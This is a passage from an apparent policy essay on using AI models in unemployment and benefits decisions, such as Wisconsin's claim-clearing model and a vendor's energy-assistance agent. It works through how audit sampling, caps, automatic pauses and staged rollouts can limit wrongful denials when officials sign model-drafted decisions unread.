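Ho and colleagues report that the tool removed 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, with a projected weekly error rate of 5.5% to 26.8%. If those projections were right, the tool wrongly removed between 9,300 and 45,400 holds. A state official nevertheless said that the AI "made no mistakes". Under the federal quality measure, 29 to 33% of human decisions were faulty, but that measure also counts procedural faults, so it does not show whether the tool did better or worse than staff.

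The true error rate is unknown because the projections relied on the model's confidence scores and the comparison from November. If the mix of claims changed in the spring, the model could have become less accurate without the projections showing it. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Report 21-23* (2021) classed the weak monitoring of the model's continuing accuracy as a significant deficiency. The Bureau's *Recommendations* called for procedures to monitor that accuracy and for written assurance from the federal government that the model met federal requirements. The agency rejected ongoing testing. According to Ho and colleagues, it seems to have taken the call for testing as a demand to retrain the model, and it considered retraining necessary only after a major change, such as a new law.

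People whom the software wrongly approves may have to repay the money. Someone who receives $300 a week by mistake owes $600 if the agency notices after two weeks and $6,000 after twenty. Quick discovery helped in a separate case in Wisconsin. WPR's *Wisconsin Officials Overpaid $21.2M In Unemployment Benefits Due To April Technology Issue* reports that after a technology error on 29 April, the agency recovered $19.6 million in overpayments the same day. Agencies that let software approve claims should therefore audit approvals as well. They could also promise not to reclaim money from people who answered their questions honestly, if the law allows that.

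Letting a model approve claims but not deny them prevents wrongful denials only if the model has no part in the denials that officials make. If the model drafts a denial for every claim it cannot clear, and officials sign those drafts unread, the agency loses that protection. Even the label "not cleared" could prejudice officials, so they should receive these files in the same form as any other claim, without a score or proposed outcome. The model can still cause delays, for instance if it regularly fails to clear people who had two jobs.

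A more recent system helps process applications for assistance with household energy bills. *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, the only account of it, is by Rachapudi and Knospe, two employees of the vendor, Promise. They say that a language model reads the documents, while fixed code calculates income and looks up the limits. The system recommends approvals, flags incomplete documents and routes difficult cases to people. They claim that it sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month, with precision above 96%, compared with about 90% for human reviewers.

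Precision normally means the share of positive results that are correct, and the positive results here are presumably approvals. If so, the figure leaves out eligible households that the system failed to approve. Rachapudi and Knospe also do not rule out the system recommending a denial, and a household with an "incomplete" file may be denied even without such a recommendation.

### How many files to audit

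An audit of randomly chosen decisions can find errors that neither officials nor claimants have noticed. If a defect affects a share p of files, the chance that a sample of n files contains at least one affected file is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agency that wants a 95% chance needs the following sample sizes.

| Share of files with the defect | Files to audit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
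| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the office hardly matters, so a small state needs almost as many audits as a large one. The choice of files to sample matters much more. If a defect affects 2% of denials and one claim in five is denied, it affects only 0.4% of all claims. To have the same chance of finding the defect, the agency would have to audit 748 claims drawn from the whole caseload but only 149 if it sampled denials separately.

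A single affected file may look like an ordinary mistake, so an agency needs to audit 313 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a defect that affects 2% of files. It could also investigate the cause of every wrong decision it finds, which would make a smaller sample more useful.

The auditor has to decide the claim without seeing the draft, the model's summary or the official's decision. Otherwise she is open to the same influence as the official, and the audit could confirm the official's mistake. She also needs the original documents and sometimes a new conversation with the claimant, because the file will not contain facts that nobody recorded at the interview.

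This makes audits slow. If each takes two hours, one auditor can complete four a day and will need 38 working days to reach 149. Five auditors would need eight. In an office that signs 24 wrong drafts a day, 912 claimants would be affected in that time with one auditor, and 192 with five.

The federal government already requires audits of this kind in unemployment insurance. States normally investigate 450 paid and 450 denied claims a year, gathering new facts where necessary. But in the year to June 2021, while the model was clearing holds, Wisconsin completed only 162 audits of denials. It was required to complete 192, a number already reduced because the US Department of Labor had let it suspend these audits for two quarters. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau checked 40 audit reports and found that the agency had submitted four without recording a detailed supervisory review. The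 agency cited staff shortages, complex claims and the pandemic workload. An agency may need its audits most during a crisis, so it should avoid moving auditors to the backlog.

### Caps, pauses and small starts

Because audits take time, an agency can also limit how many people a defect affects before the next audit. It might allow 500 denials for a particular reason, then hold back further ones until auditors have checked a sample. The defect could then cause at most 500 wrongful denials before the check.

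Michigan could have stopped MiDAS this way. At the final review's 85% reversal rate, an audit of 20 findings that software alone had resolved would have found about 17 that the agency could not support. The reviewers applied a stricter standard, but even half that number would have been alarming. With a limit of 500, tens of thousands of people might never have been accused.

The limit must apply to the whole office, and officials must be free to hold a correct denial instead of approving the claim. While a denial is held, a person who already receives benefits can keep them, perhaps building up an overpayment, but a new applicant has to wait longer for a decision she can appeal.

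An automatic pause works similarly but is triggered by unusual numbers. Suppose an office decides 6,000 claims a week and normally denies 1,200 of them. Chance alone would rarely push denials above about 1,300, so the agency sets the software to stop issuing them at that number. If a new defect wrongly denies 2% of all claimants, it adds about 120 denials a week, enough to trigger the pause in roughly three weeks out of four. A daily limit with the same tolerance usually wouldn't be triggered, because the extra 24 denials would fall within normal variation.

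Claims change with the seasons and the economy, so an alarm based on denials will sometimes trigger an unnecessary pause. It can also miss a defect that has been there from the start, because the agency would regard the resulting denials as normal. Counting denials by reason and comparing them with the period before the tool would help with both problems. An alarm based on denials alone will not detect underpayments.

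A pause should stop denials but let payments continue, because suspending a payment while the agency checks a claim can do the same immediate harm as a denial. During the pandemic, California instead stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a fraud-detection system had flagged. Ho and colleagues report that more than half of them, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate.

A staged rollout limits how many claimants a defect affects before it is found. If the office with 1,200 claims a day uses the model for only 12 of them, it will have 156 drafts after 13 working days. If the agency audits them all, it has a better than 95% chance of finding a defect that occurs in 2% of drafts. By then the defect will have affected about three claimants, compared with 312 under a full launch. The agency can expand in steps after clean audits, but a small trial can still miss rare defects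 or problems that appear only when officials are busy.

Each new version of the model needs its own trial, because an update can introduce errors that the old version did not make. The agency should also be able to return to the previous version if the new one performs worse. Federal guidance already asks US federal agencies to require this of vendors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that an agency should have to go through a new legal process before making any update that amounts to changing the rule the model applies.

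### If every official signs unread

Some of these safeguards protect claimants even when officials do not read the drafts. In the following example, a defect produces 24 wrongly drafted denials a day in an office that handles 1,200 claims. Officials sign all of them, and without the safeguard the agency would discover the defect after 60 working days.

| Safeguard | Wrongful denials before the agency reacts |
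|---|---|
| None | 1,440 |
| Deciding first, links to the file or written reasons | 1,440 |
| Automatic pause at 1,300 denials a week | Probably 120 to 240 |
| Blind audit of 20 files a day | Probably 192 or fewer |
| Limit of 100 denials for one reason between audits | 100 or fewer |
| Start with 1% of claims and audit every draft | About 3 |
| Approve-only, with no drafted denials | None |

The figures for audits and limits hold only if an auditor recognises the defect when she sees it. The approve-only figure counts only denials, so it leaves out people who wait longer because the model failed to clear their claims.

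With planted errors, managers would see on the first day that officials had caught none of the 12 fakes. Review times might show even sooner that officials weren't reading the drafts. Neither check would identify the defect, but managers would know that the signatures were worthless and could stop issuing denials. A caseload limit would hold the office to 1,200 drafts a day, although officials who don't read them could sign many more.

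The safeguards at the top of the table are still worth having if officials make some effort. An audit can miss a defect that affects one file in a thousand, but an attentive official might spot it while reviewing an affected file. She can also stop a wrong denial before the claimant receives it, which an audit of finished decisions cannot do. But an agency that has not measured how often its officials catch errors should assume they catch none when it sets its limits.

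Managers can let these safeguards lapse, just as officials can stop reading. Wisconsin's agency refused ongoing tests and fell behind on its audits. Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency has audited the system against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to maintain the safeguards. Each system would also have a dossier recording its purpose, versions, evaluations and monitoring. One evaluation could support many decisions, so the cost of evaluation would grow more slowly than the caseload.

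The proposal mainly concerns federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and SNAP. An audit can also become a formality. Still, if Nevada had a similar rule and a referee signed a draft that omitted a worker's texts to her supervisor, the court could ask, before accepting the referee's findings, how often the agency's referees catch such omissions.
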